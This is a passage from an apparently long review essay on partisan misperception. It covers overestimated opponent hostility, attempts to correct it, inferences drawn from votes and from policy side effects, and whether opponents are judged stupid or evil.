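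Some participants read about "Party A" and "Party B" instead, and predicted how Party B would react to Party A's proposal. They overestimated Party B's hostility about as much as participants who saw the real names. People seem to expect any party to react badly when a rival threatens its interests. A wish to think badly of one's opponents can't easily explain the result, because nobody has Party B as an opponent, although some participants may have pictured the real parties anyway.

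The fourth experiment used 536 people who matched the American population on age, gender, ethnicity, education and income, and each judged all five scenarios. The overestimate was smaller but still clear. If actual dislike averaged 50, the odds ratio would put the average prediction at about 68. Lees and Cikara excluded another 364 people who misidentified which party was acting, so the result applies to fairly attentive readers.

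This experiment also asked some people to predict how another member of their *own* party would react to the rival's proposal. On the same illustrative scale, their average prediction would be about 58. Republicans thought other Republicans would dislike the Democratic proposal somewhat more than Republicans said they did, and Democrats thought Republicans would dislike it more still. The disagreement between these two sets of observers was modest.

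Other research has also found that people overestimate their own side's hostility. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes studies by You and Lee in which partisans saw more pressure within their party to hate the other side than most of them wanted.

### When the proposal is a favour

In the third experiment, Lees and Cikara reversed the proposals, so the party that controlled the redistricting board offered to share control. The 499 participants either predicted how much the other party would like and support such an offer, or themselves rated an offer from the other party.

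This time the predictions were accurate on average. For predictions of support, the confidence interval rules out an average error of more than about 6 points in either direction around a midpoint of 50. Participants also correctly predicted that Democrats would be slightly more positive than Republicans.

So Armstrong's claim that observers agree with the actor can hold between political rivals, on a political subject. The subject and the parties were the same as in the first experiment, and the main difference was whether the proposal would harm or benefit the other party. This suggests that the easy cases can include politics, as long as the groups' interests don't clash, as well as simple scenes like a dot moving towards a goal.

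The result also shows that the earlier errors did not arise simply because people exaggerated how self-interested their opponents are. That exaggeration should have led them to overestimate how pleased their opponents would be with a gift, and it didn't.

But the comparison isn't perfect. The questions changed along with the proposals, from how much people would dislike something to how much they would like it, and people may be better at predicting approval. Lees and Cikara also didn't randomly assign people to the hostile or generous version within one experiment. Accurate averages can also hide individual errors that cancel out.

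An experiment on men and women bears on the weaker claim that one person's reading of another is at least informative. The 286 participants considered changes such as opening a single-gender school choir to the other gender. Women overestimated how much men would dislike losing out, while men's predictions about women were not significantly wrong. But men and women made similar predictions about each other, and the men's were closer because women actually disliked the changes more, not because men were more perceptive. The predictions therefore missed a real difference between the groups, whereas in the cooperative experiment predictions had reflected one. This is what we would expect if people applied a standard guess about rivals instead of reading them, though three scenarios are too few to conclude much.

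### Are people hiding how much they mind?

All these comparisons treat people's own ratings as accurate. Lees and Cikara acknowledge that people may play down their reactions, which would make the predictions less wrong than they look. A Republican might tell a researcher that equal control of the board is fine because it sounds fair, but still be furious if it happened.

Participants had less reason to play down the feelings of others in their party than their own, so their predictions about their party are a useful check on their self-reports. If we treat those predictions as the true figures, between half and two thirds of the rival party's overestimate remains, depending on the rating. Participants may still have protected their party's reputation, so the true figures could be higher, but they would have to be hiding a lot for the rival party's predictions to be correct.

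The predictors may also not have believed everything they said. They earned a small flat fee, with no reward for accuracy. In the experiment by Waytz and colleagues, a prize for accuracy led partisans to describe their opponents much more kindly.

A harder problem is that participants were reacting to a few lines about an imaginary proposal. In a real fight over a redistricting board, party leaders would tell their supporters that the other side was trying to steal the next election, and the supporters would probably become angrier. Someone who predicted a rating of 80 may have been remembering fights like that. Lees and Cikara recommend studying real disputes as they happen. Until somebody does, their results show that people misjudge how ordinary supporters react when they calmly read about a proposal, but do not necessarily show that people misjudge how those supporters behave in politics.

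### From dislike to obstruction

Lees and Cikara next asked whether these predictions affect beliefs about motives. In a survey, 212 people predicted the other party's reaction and then rated how strongly they agreed that its members "are purposefully obstructing the process". The more dislike they predicted, the more they agreed, with correlations of about 0.3 for all three ratings. Predicted dislike accounts for about a tenth of the variation in this belief.

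It isn't obvious why the correlation should be positive. If Republicans really detest a bill, that is enough to explain why they block it, and there is less need to suppose spite. One explanation is that the question doesn't separate spite from principle, since people can purposefully obstruct a bill because they sincerely think it is bad. Another is naive realism, which would lead a Democrat who thinks equal control of the board is plainly fair to suspect anyone who hates the idea. The review *Partisan Animosity as Blame* describes a similar process, in which exaggerated beliefs about opponents' attitudes lead people to see them as violent or callous.

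Causation could also run the other way, because people who already see the other party as obstructive will expect it to dislike more proposals. To test this, Lees and Cikara changed the beliefs of some participants in an experiment with 1,122 people. Everyone predicted the other party's reaction, and the average prediction was 22 points too high. The control group then saw only their own predictions again, while a second group also saw the other party's actual average from the fourth experiment. Everyone then rated how much the other party was obstructing on purpose.

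Seeing the true figure lowered this rating by about 4 points out of 100, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 7.7. Ratings fell by about the same amount in another group that also saw their own party's average. Ratings fell mostly among people whose predictions had been badly wrong. The published coefficients imply a fall of about 10 points for someone whose prediction was 44 points too high, and little or no change for someone who had predicted correctly.

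Overestimating opponents' dislike contributes to the belief in obstruction, but it probably isn't the main source. In this experiment, each extra point of overestimation was associated with about 0.44 points more belief in obstruction. If the overestimate caused all of that, correcting an average error of 22 points should have lowered the belief by nearly 10 points, but the belief fell by only 4. Either many participants didn't fully accept the corrected figure, or part of the correlation exists because suspicious people expect more dislike.

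A week later, Lees and Cikara asked the participants about the other party's obstruction in general, and 73% replied. They found no remaining effect, though they say the follow-up was probably too small to detect one.

### Twenty-six countries

*The general fault in our fault lines* (Ruggeri, Većkalov and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of these experiments with 10,207 people. Lees and Cikara advised on the study but had no final say over the methods. In each country, the researchers chose two opposed groups, such as left and right, government and opposition, or Jewish and Arab Israelis. They reused the original proposals where those made sense and replaced the others with proposals of similar importance.

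In 25 of the 26 countries, people overestimated how negatively the other group would react. Across all combinations of country, proposal and rating, 89% of the differences between predicted and actual reactions were in this direction, and 57% were larger than the average difference in the original American study.

The size of the error varied considerably between countries and even more between proposals. The researchers found no pattern in which countries had larger errors. The two groups in a country usually made similar mistakes, as in Austria, Slovenia and Sweden, but in the United States and Switzerland one group reacted more negatively than the other.

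Sudan was the exception. One of its two groups disliked four of the five proposals much more than its rivals did, and the rivals underestimated that dislike. This could be a real limit on the finding, but about a third of the Sudanese sample was recruited through a single non-profit group, and the definition of the two sides changed at the last minute.

The samples have other weaknesses. More than half of the participants had a university degree, conservatives were harder to recruit, and only nine countries recruited the planned 240 people. The researchers also excluded the many people who identified with neither side, so the finding is about people who identify with one of two opposed sides.

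For Armstrong's claim, the choice of proposals matters more. Ruggeri and colleagues did not allow proposals that clearly belonged to one side, such as an abortion ban in the United States. This makes the comparison between countries fairer but leaves out the disputes where the two sides disagree most. If Democrats predicted that Republicans would intensely dislike a law protecting abortion, they might well be right. People may overestimate the other side's dislike most when they see a party conflict in what the other side considers a fairly dull question, such as one about donations or highway names.

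In ten of the countries, the team also showed some participants the other group's true average. They did this only for the proposal with the largest misjudgement in each country, where the correction was most likely to have an effect. In every country except Serbia, belief in deliberate obstruction was lower among people who saw the average, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. As in the original study, the correction mainly helped people whose estimates had been most wrong. It weakened the link between overestimating dislike and believing in obstruction by a little more than a quarter.

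### Correcting more serious beliefs

Later researchers applied the same method to beliefs with higher stakes. Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*, proposed that partisans support violence partly because they think their rivals do. Druckman (2022), in *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy*, reports that the study found partisans overestimated their rivals' support for violence by between 245% and 442%, and that learning the true figure reduced their own support by 29% to 44%. Understatement is a more serious worry with political violence, since few people like to admit that they approve of it. Druckman found that people who care more about how they present themselves reported less support for it.

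Politicians may misperceive their opponents, as voters do. Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023) found that correcting state legislators' misperceptions of the other party reduced their support for undemocratic practices, as it had with voters (*Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*).

*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest comparison, the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, which tested 25 short online treatments on 32,059 Americans. In one, which was close to Lees and Cikara's design, participants estimated how many opponents would oppose actions by a state legislature that could benefit the participants' own party, and then saw how those opponents had actually answered. This treatment reduced animosity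 towards the other party by somewhere between 2 and 3.3 points out of 100, and 16 of the other treatments did better. The best, a video of people with different politics getting on well, reduced it by 10.5 points.

Corrections worked better when they addressed the outcome directly. Telling people how few of their opponents supported undemocratic practices reduced their own support for such practices by 5.8 points, more than any other treatment. Participants in another treatment learned that the average opponent would not accept disasters, such as many COVID-19 deaths, in exchange for a better chance of winning the next election. This is close to correcting a belief about motive. It reduced animosity but increased support for undemocratic practices.

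Animosity can therefore fall without people becoming more committed to fair play. The study also did not measure why participants thought their opponents acted as they did, so it can't show whether any treatment changed those explanations. Its real-money results, however, are consistent with some change in behaviour. Participants who received no treatment gave an opponent 17.6 of 50 cents, and the treatments raised this by an average of 2.2 cents.

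Two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues questioned some of the participants again. Among treatments that had worked at first, about a third of the effect on animosity remained, and only 7% of the effect on support for undemocratic practices.

### When somebody disputes the correction

In these experiments, the correction was the only evidence on offer. In politics, someone usually has a reason to contradict it. Druckman tested what happens then with 1,384 American partisans. Some saw no correction, some saw the other party's true answers, and some saw the true answers along with a reason to doubt them. The reason was either a reminder that polls can be unreliable, or unflattering evidence about the other party. For example, Democrats read that most Republicans thought the January 6 rioters were protecting democracy. The averages for participants' own attitudes, out of 100, were:

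| | Support for partisan violence | Support for undemocratic practices |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.9 | 27.9 |
| Correction alone | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Correction and doubt about polls | 14.5 | 26.1 |
| Correction and unflattering evidence | 12.8 | 24.4 |

The correction worked well by itself, but a short paragraph undid most of its effect. People may have been responding sensibly to what they read, rather than looking for an excuse to think badly of their opponents. The unflattering evidence came from real studies, and the warning about polls quoted a professional association of pollsters. It is reasonable to rely less on a figure after learning that it may be unreliable.

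*Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* (2024) casts more doubt on corrections, even without competing information. It combined 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and found only weak evidence that corrections work. In new experiments with 2,846 people, the researchers successfully changed what Americans believed about the other party's members, policies and support for undemocratic practices, but this had no consistent effect on animosity or on participants' own support for violence or undemocratic practices. The study followed another 9,810 partisans over a year. Their beliefs about what the other party would support often moved by 16 to 23 percentage points from one survey to the next, while their hostility stayed fairly stable. Many of these beliefs may therefore be loose guesses that people make when asked, and correcting them may not change the hostility.

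This criticism applies less to the experiments on obstruction, because they measured a belief about the other party's purpose, which is closer to the corrected belief than animosity or support for violence is. But nobody has tested whether that effect would persist after a competing message. A Democrat who learns that Republicans don't much mind a proposal could easily become suspicious again after seeing Republican senators block it. *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy* suggests that people infer what a party's supporters value from the actions of its most visible members, even if those members are unrepresentative.

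In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans discuss a political issue with a chatbot that played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. People who talked to an opponent who agreed with them felt about 4 points warmer towards the other party than people who talked to an agreeing member of their own party. They also placed the other party 11 points closer to their own position on the issue. Their own opinions barely changed.

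Talking to a member of one's own party who disagreed also reduced polarisation, but mainly because people felt cooler towards their own side. A month or more later, people no longer felt warmer towards the other party or saw it as closer to their own position. The only measured effect on polarisation that lasted was that people who had disagreed with someone from their own party still saw that party as further from their views.

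## What a vote, or a policy's side effects, is taken to reveal

Each proposal in Lees and Cikara's studies did one main thing, such as renaming a highway, but political choices usually do several things at once. A voter who wants a candidate's tax cuts also gets the candidate's immigration policy, and a government that closes coal mines to clean the air also puts miners out of work. People who make such choices may want only some of the consequences, and observers have to guess which ones.

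### What one vote establishes

Suppose a voter compares two candidates on two issues. On some agreed scale, candidate A would cut taxes by 2 points more than candidate B and is 8 points stricter on immigration. The voter's weights, w_tax and w_imm, measure how much she likes each extra point, and a weight is negative if she dislikes it. If nothing else matters to her, she votes for A when

2·w_tax + 8·w_imm > 0

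Her vote for A establishes only that this sum is positive. Three very different people would all vote the same way:

| Voter | w_tax | w_imm | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tax cuts, dislikes the immigration policy | 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Wants both equally | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Dislikes the tax cuts, wants the immigration policy | −1 | 1 | 6 |

The first voter supports A despite the immigration policy. The problem here is similar to Mindermann and Armstrong's but milder, and it arises even though the observer knows that the voter chooses competently.

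The vote is still evidence of what she wants. Suppose an observer starts with no idea of her views and treats the two weights as independent, each drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero. After the vote, the observer should think it 92% likely that she favours the stricter immigration policy, but only 58% likely that she favours the tax cuts. The vote reveals more about immigration because the 8-point difference on that issue usually decides the sign of the sum.

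So it is sensible to infer something about a voter from her candidate's most extreme position, but the inference weakens when she could have had other reasons for her vote. If the candidates also differ by 10 points on something else she might care about, such as their party, the 92% falls to 71%.

### Why people voted for Trump

Barasz, Kim and Evangelidis, in *I know why you voted for Trump* (2019), found that observers rely heavily on extremity to infer why someone chose an option. In seven studies with more than 2,000 participants, the more extreme people thought a feature of the option was, the more they thought it had mattered to the chooser. The researchers call this the value-weight heuristic, a rule of thumb for inferring a feature's weight (how much the chooser cared about it) from its value (how extreme it is).

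IESE Insight's *Are We Perceiving More Polarization Than There Actually Is?* describes the first two studies. Five days after the 2016 presidential election, 300 people who had voted for Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump gave the reasons for their own vote and guessed at other people's. Clinton voters tended to think Trump's immigration policy had been important to his supporters, and rated it as more important than Trump voters themselves did. Trump voters put more weight on his economic policies. Clinton voters who thought immigration had mattered more also viewed Trump voters less favourably, but as with the Iraq war, the unfavourable view could have come first.

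In the second study, more than 200 people considered a hypothetical person who had decided to move to Fort Lauderdale, Florida, or Fort Worth, Texas. They rated how extreme the weather was there and how much it had mattered to the decision. People who thought the weather was more extreme also thought it had mattered more. According to Esade, the business school where two of the researchers later worked, this was true even after the team controlled for the city. So two people could explain a move to the same city differently because they disagreed about its weather.

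The inference doesn't depend on hostility, since hardly anyone resents people who move to Florida. According to Barasz and colleagues, an extreme feature makes observers feel they know more about what the chooser prefers, and they then treat that feature as more important. Someone who sees a stranger in fluorescent green reading glasses may feel sure the stranger chose them for the colour, when they might have been the only pair in his prescription.

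The weather study shows how people infer a motive, but it can't show that they get it wrong, because a hypothetical person has no real reasons to check the inference against. So we can't tell from the two studies how much of the Clinton voters' error would have occurred without hostility. But they show how a rule that involves no hostility could produce a partisan pattern. A Clinton voter may see a ban on Muslims entering the country as extreme, while a Trump voter sees it as a moderate precaution. If both apply the same rule to a vote for Trump, the Clinton voter will conclude that the ban mattered more to that vote than the Trump voter will. People generally think their opponents' policies are more extreme than their own side's, so the rule will often lead them to attribute to their opponents the motive they find most objectionable.

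Researchers could test whether dislike adds anything to this by comparing Clinton voters with people who supported neither candidate but thought the immigration policy was just as extreme. If the two groups still differed in how much they thought the policy mattered, something other than its perceived extremity would have to explain the difference.

Clinton voters may also have named immigration because they had heard so much about it. PsyPost's *New research reveals the policy recall gap* reports that people who could name one of Trump's policies named immigration most often. A policy can be memorable without being extreme, and the election doesn't show which of these explains the Clinton voters' answers.

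### Are voters right about their own reasons?

The first study counts Clinton voters as wrong because they disagreed with what Trump voters reported. However, *Clinton voters inaccurately fixate on Trump’s extreme positions* (Dolan, 2018) quotes Barasz as saying that some people really are motivated by extreme features, and that the researchers have no data on how often observers make the error.

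Voters' reports of their own motives may be wrong. Some Trump voters may have preferred to tell a researcher that they cared about jobs, and others may not have known what moved them. The political scientists Leeper and Robison found that the importance people say they place on an issue plays an insignificant role in how they vote, although scholars since the 1960s have argued that it should matter.

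The word "important" is also ambiguous. The second voter in the table above cares equally about each point of tax cuts and each point of immigration policy, so she could truthfully call the two issues equally important. But immigration supplies 8 of the 10 points by which she prefers candidate A, so an observer who says that it mattered more to her vote is also right. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* gives evidence that people answer as she would. In decision analysis, the weight on a feature should grow with the difference between the best and worst available options on that feature. In two experiments, people who rated importance directly made no such adjustment. If Trump voters also rated their general concern about an issue and ignored how far apart the candidates were on it, they would have understated how much immigration contributed to their vote.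 Some of the gap between their answers and the Clinton voters' would then exist because the two groups read the question differently.

A better way to find the weights is to observe more choices. Suppose the voter in the example would also choose a candidate who was 2 points ahead on tax cuts but 8 points *more lenient* on immigration:

2·w_tax − 8·w_imm > 0

Both sums can be positive only if w_tax is more than four times the size of w_imm, whichever way she leans on immigration. Together, the two choices show that a point of tax cuts matters far more to her than a point of immigration policy, which one choice alone could not show.

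Alvarez and Morrier (2025) used this principle in *Do Polarized Issues Carry More Weight in Voter Decision-Making?*, running conjoint experiments just after the 2022 congressional elections. In these experiments, people choose between invented candidates whose positions vary from one pair to the next. An issue counts as important if agreeing with a candidate about it strongly affects people's choices. If researchers measured Trump voters' weights this way, they could check both the Clinton voters' guesses and the Trump voters' own accounts against them. The weights would still come from choices between invented candidates, with no history of party loyalty or year-long campaign to influence them.

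Without such data, even specialists disagree. INET's *Economic Distress Did Drive Trump’s Win* objects that most analysts attribute Trump's victory overwhelmingly to racial resentment, sexism and dislike of immigrants. It accepts that these motivated many voters, especially in the 2016 Republican primaries, but argues that economic factors mattered too. Fiorina (2024) concludes that even a disinterested expert would find it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to work out how much each kind of motive contributed. Few of the experts may have been disinterested. In *Race and the Race for the White House*, al-Gharbi argues that researchers tend to dislike Trump and so approached his supporters with uncharitable expectations, which shaped how they designed and analysed their studies.

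The Clinton voters' guess has some support. *Beyond Changing Minds* describes opponents of immigration as giving the issue more importance than its supporters do. An observer who knew this would have a reason, apart from the policy's extremity, to think it had swayed people who agreed with Trump about immigration. But this doesn't support the guess about voters who disagreed with him on immigration and voted for him anyway.

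In *Trade-offs in Economic Preferences*, Wiwad, Waldfogel and colleagues ran four studies with 6,118 people. They asked how Democrats and Republicans choose between reducing poverty, increasing equality and promoting efficiency when these goals conflict, and how each party thinks the other would choose. The two parties made very similar trade-offs, but partisans believed they were far apart. This is a closer test of inferred weights than the Trump study, because participants had to give up some of one goal to get more of another and couldn't call everything important.

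### Knobe's chairman

Like a candidate's other positions, a policy's side effects leave open whether the people behind the policy wanted them, regretted them or didn't care. Even outside politics, people judge this differently when the side effect is harmful.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story about the chairman of a company. In the version half of them read, his vice-president tells him that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other half read a version in which the programme helps the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent to that.

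Of the participants who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally. Knobe then gave another 42 people a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. In one version he sends his soldiers into the line of fire, and in the other he sends them out of it. Of those who read the first version, 77% said he harmed the soldiers intentionally, while 30% of those who read the second said he helped them intentionally. Across both experiments, participants rated the characters' blame for harm at 4.8 out of 6 on average, but their praise for help at only 1.4.

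Later researchers have repeated the finding with many stories and age groups, and *The Dual Process model* calls it highly robust, but researchers disagree about what it means. In the terms used above, the chairman reports a weight of zero on the environment in both versions. People who say that he harmed it intentionally may not be denying this. Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, suggests that they see the harm as a cost he knowingly accepted for profit. Similarly, a driver who pays a toll to cross a bridge pays it intentionally, though she would rather have kept her money. In the second version the chairman helps the environment, so there is no such cost for him to accept.

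People may also say "intentionally" to convey that the chairman deserves blame, a possibility that Knobe discussed in a reply to the philosophers Adams and Steadman. The details of the story may matter too. Lymer and Blomberg (2019), in *Experimental Philosophy, Ethnomethodology, and Intentional Action*, point out that the story differs significantly from the abstract description behind Knobe's interpretation. For example, the vice-president says in one version that the programme will raise profits *but* harm the environment, and in the other that it will raise profits *and* help the environment. The "but" makes the harm sound like an objection, which the chairman then dismisses.

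This matters for motive attribution because people judge what the chairman wanted as well as whether he caused the harm intentionally. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* reports that people are also more likely to say he was in favour of the outcome when it was harmful, even though he has told them that he doesn't care. Observers can evidently agree with one another about what an actor wants and still disagree with the actor's own account, even when the actor is a stranger in a story and belongs to no party.

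*Cold Side-Effect Effect* reports that emotion does not explain why moral considerations influence judgements of intention. People don't have to be angry with someone to judge that he caused a harm intentionally. So when a Democrat says that Republicans meant to do some harm, part of that judgement may come from how people judge harm in general.

### When the policy belongs to the other party

Goya-Tocchetto, Kay and colleagues (2022), in *The partisan trade-off bias*, found that partisanship also affects how people judge a policy's side effects. In five studies with 1,236 people, covering four areas of policy, participants tended to see harmful side effects as intended when the other party proposed the policy, and as a regrettable trade-off when their own party did.

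Suppose a carbon tax cleans the air and closes coal mines. A Democrat who supports it may say that the job losses are sad but necessary. A Republican may say that Democrats have always looked down on miners and are glad the mines are closing. The first explanation assumes that Democrats give the job losses negative weight, and the second assumes that the weight is positive. Both fit the policy if the Democrats who passed it care enough about clean air. The two parties can swap explanations when the policy is a tax cut that leaves less money for public services.

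Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues trace the bias to distrust of the other party. The bias shrank when they manipulated how much participants trusted the people behind a policy, so they succeeded in changing how people explained the other side's actions, which Waytz and colleagues had not done with their Israeli respondents. They also found that the bias makes people less willing to accept political deals. In the case of the mines, if Democrats regret the job losses, Republicans can ask for money to retrain the miners. But Republicans who think the job losses are the aim have less reason to expect Democrats to keep that bargain.

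Knobe's finding can't by itself explain a gap between the parties, because people who judge harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones should do so for both parties' policies. But the two effects could combine without any distrust. Suppose Republicans mind miners losing their jobs more than Democrats do. The more Knobe's participants blamed or praised a character for an effect, the more they tended to call it intentional (a correlation of 0.53), so Republicans might see more intention behind the job losses for that reason alone. They would then see just as much intention if a Republican president closed the mines.

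The clearest way to separate these explanations is to keep the policy the same and change only the party. Researchers of partisan bias often do this. Ditto (2019) defends a meta-analysis of 51 experiments in which liberals and conservatives judged otherwise identical information, and both found it more convincing when it suited their politics. Unsafe Science's *Political Tribalism in Today's America* describes a study based on real acts by presidents of both parties. Participants read that a president, randomly named as either Trump or a Democrat, had ordered a drone strike that killed suspected terrorists and probably some civilians. The researchers asked whether participants supported such strikes. They could have measured the partisan trade-off bias by asking whether the president minded the civilian deaths. Adding a version in which the strike happened to save civilians would also measure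 Knobe's effect.

Party may make less difference when people judge other kinds of intention. In *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies*, Reins and Wiegmann ran two preregistered experiments in which 1,040 people judged whether political figures who spread misinformation had lied. Sharing a party with the figure had only a weak effect on the answers. People usually reserve the word "lie" for a deliberate attempt to deceive, so we might have expected them to excuse their own side much more often. The results may differ because the figures in these cases deceived people on purpose, whereas people can dispute the purpose behind a side effect.

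An experiment on race suggests the same thing. In the first study reported in *Observers’ motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors’ intent*, the race of a person who caused harm affected people's judgements only when the evidence of intent was mixed, because the person had meant harm in a general way but had hardly meant to cause it at that moment. The researchers expected a person's politics to have the same effect. If they are right, party will affect judgements most when the evidence about motive is mixed, as it nearly always is for a policy with a foreseeable side effect.

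### Could the distrust be deserved?

A Republican might defend the harsher judgement by arguing that the carbon tax isn't the first thing Democrats have done to mining towns. On this view, Democrats have had many chances to protect the miners and haven't taken them, so it is reasonable to doubt that they regret the job losses now. A Democrat could say something similar about Republicans and public services. Both would be right to consider past conduct, because it is evidence of what people want.

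Some distrust does seem to come from what people believe about a party's record. *Why Democratic voters intensely dislike the Republican Party* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which Democrats' increasingly negative feelings towards Republicans came from a perception that the party actively opposes policies to reduce racial inequality, regardless of how they felt about the party's racial make-up. A Democrat who believes this will naturally suspect the motives behind a Republican voting law whose side effect is to keep black citizens from the polls.

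Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues' experiment on trust shows that distrust leads people to see harm as intended. Someone with good reason for distrust would draw the same conclusion, so the experiment doesn't count against this defence.

But the defence can't justify both parties in full. Democrats who show the bias think Republicans want the harm from Republican policies more than Democrats want the harm from Democratic ones, and Republicans who show it think the opposite. If both are talking about the same kinds of harm, at least one of them is wrong. They could both be partly right if each party cares less about the people its own policies tend to hurt, as the example of miners and public services suggests. Suspicion is common on both sides. Schwalbe, Cohen and Ross found that during the 2016 campaign, supporters of each candidate thought the other candidate's supporters were more influenced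 by bias and less by appropriate considerations, to roughly the same degree.

Researchers could test the defence by giving participants a senator's voting record. Some would read about a Democratic senator who had voted three times to help mining towns before backing the carbon tax, and others about a Republican senator with the same votes. If people distrust the other party only because of what its members have done, they should judge the two senators similarly. If Republicans still think that the Democrat wanted the mines to close, they are relying on her party more than her record. A defender could reply that her party's record is also evidence about her, so the experiment should include a version in which she has cast enough votes for mining towns to outweigh it.

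It would also help to choose policies that hurt the party's own voters. Suppose a Republican tariff lowers the income of farmers in strongly Republican counties. Nothing in the party's past suggests that it wants to harm farmers, so if the defence is right, Democrats should see the loss as an unwanted side effect. If they call it intended, something else must explain their answer, perhaps Knobe's effect or a general readiness to think badly of Republicans.

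These experiments would show whether people use past conduct consistently, but not whether the harsh judgement is accurate. To test that, researchers need to see politicians face a choice like the one Halevy and colleagues added to their game, which let players help their own team without harming the other. Legislators sometimes face a similar choice, as when an opponent of the carbon tax proposes an amendment that keeps the tax but uses part of the revenue to pay the miners' wages while they retrain. If the tax's sponsors accept the amendment, that is some evidence that they regretted the job losses. But they might reject it because they wanted the money for something else, so the most informative amendments are those that would spare the miners without hindering the sponsors' other aims. Researchers could collect such votes, ask each party's supporters to guess how the other party's legislators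 had voted, and compare the guesses with the actual votes.

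## Bad motives or bad reasoning: how opponents' errors are explained

A politician may also do harm that she neither wanted nor foresaw. Suppose a city councillor votes to cap rents, and the cap will leave the city with 500 fewer affordable flats because landlords will sell and builders will go elsewhere. A critic who knows this can explain her vote in two ways. Perhaps she wants more affordable flats and wrongly expects the cap to add 500. Or perhaps she knows the cap will reduce the number and wants that result, because the homeowners who elect her don't want poorer neighbours.

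Let w be the value she puts on each extra affordable flat, and b the change in the number of flats that she expects from the cap. If nothing else matters to her, she votes for it when w × b is positive:

| Explanation | w | b | w × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good aim, false belief | +1 | +500 | +500 |
| Bad aim, true belief | −1 | −500 | +500 |

The two minus signs cancel, as they did in Mindermann and Armstrong's reversed planner and reward, so the vote fits both explanations equally well.

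The critic's best response depends on which explanation is right. If the councillor is mistaken, he should show her what happened to building in other cities, which would give her a reason to change her vote. If she wants fewer flats, that evidence would only reassure her that the cap will work, so he would do better to outvote her or warn her poorer constituents. Her response to the evidence is a partial test of her motives, since only a councillor who wants the flats has a reason to reconsider. But she may keep her vote because she doesn't trust his evidence, and naive realism would then lead him to assume bad faith.

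### More stupid than evil

The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that conservatives think liberals are stupid and liberals think conservatives are evil. In *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022) tested this claim in four studies of 1,650 Americans. Participants rated both sides on six descriptions of unintelligence, such as "irrational" and "don't appreciate facts", and six of immorality, such as "have bad intentions" and "don't care about others". The first two studies asked how many people on each side fitted each description, from 1 (almost no one) to 7 (almost everyone). The other two asked participants how strongly they agreed that it fitted the average Democrat or Republican, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

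| Participants | Opponents unintelligent | Opponents immoral | Own side unintelligent | Own side immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481 liberals and conservatives | 4.44 | 3.67 | 2.75 | 2.46 |
| 360 North Carolinians, about a recent vote | 4.18 | 3.19 | 2.34 | 1.88 |
| 633 Democrats and Republicans, national sample | 4.35 | 3.98 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 176 Democrats and Republicans | 4.87 | 4.18 | 2.33 | 2.16 |

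Democrats and Republicans both rated their opponents as more unintelligent than immoral, so Krauthammer was wrong about how the two sides differ. Democrats were, however, harsher overall than Republicans in the national sample.

The North Carolina study comes closest to asking people to explain an act, whereas the other studies asked what opponents are like. Three weeks after a vote on six amendments to the state constitution, including one requiring voters to show photo identification, participants learned that conservatives had generally approved all six and liberals had generally rejected them. Participants then used the same descriptions to explain why so many people on each side had voted that way. Immorality got its lowest rating here, at 3.19.

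Some of the gap between the two ratings may come from the wording, since it seems easier to agree that people are "not thinking clearly" than that they have "bad moral character". Hartman and colleagues reply that participants in the first two studies also rated their own side as more unintelligent than immoral, but milder descriptions of unintelligence would produce the same result. A better reply is that the gap was wider for opponents in every study, by 0.26 to 0.53 points, though ratings of people's own side were so low that they left less room for a gap.

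The title also understates the moral judgement. People in the national sample saw large differences between the parties in both intelligence and morality, rating their opponents 2.35 points higher than their own side on unintelligence and 2.09 points higher on immorality.

Armstrong's proposal covers judgements about how rational people are as well as what they want. If anything, partisans disagree more about each other's competence than about what they want. Two observers could agree that the councillor wanted affordable flats but disagree about whether she understood rent caps.

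### Judging how harshly the other side judges

In the last study, participants also guessed how the average Democrat sees the average Republican, and the reverse. They mostly guessed correctly that each side thinks the other more unintelligent than immoral, except that Republicans expected Democrats to consider them equally unintelligent and immoral. But members of both parties overestimated how harsh the judgements were. They did this even for their own party's judgements, so suspicion of opponents can't be the only cause. Lees and Cikara found a similar pattern when people predicted reactions to a rival's proposal.

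### Can opponents be both hateful and stupid?

Waytz and colleagues found that partisans attribute a lot of hatred to the other party. This may seem to conflict with these results, but the questions asked could explain much of the difference. Waytz and colleagues asked about love and hate, so participants could not answer that the other party was misinformed. Hartman and colleagues asked about unintelligence and immorality, but not about hatred. A Democrat could think, without contradiction, that Republicans dislike Democrats, are not especially immoral, and are wrong about nearly everything.

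The studies also differed in whom they asked about. People explaining a party's role in a conflict may think of its leaders, while people rating the average Republican presumably think of voters. Hartman and colleagues found similar gaps whether they asked about liberals and conservatives as groups or about the average party member, but they did not ask about politicians.

The setting may also matter, since Waytz and colleagues told participants to think about conflict. However, Hartman and colleagues found that people rated their opponents as more unintelligent than immoral even in a bitter dispute. In May 2020, they asked 329 people about the parties' reactions to the coronavirus pandemic, when each side was accusing the other of sacrificing lives or livelihoods. That dispute was still far from a war, and the Israelis and Palestinians were not asked whether they thought their enemies were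 mistaken.

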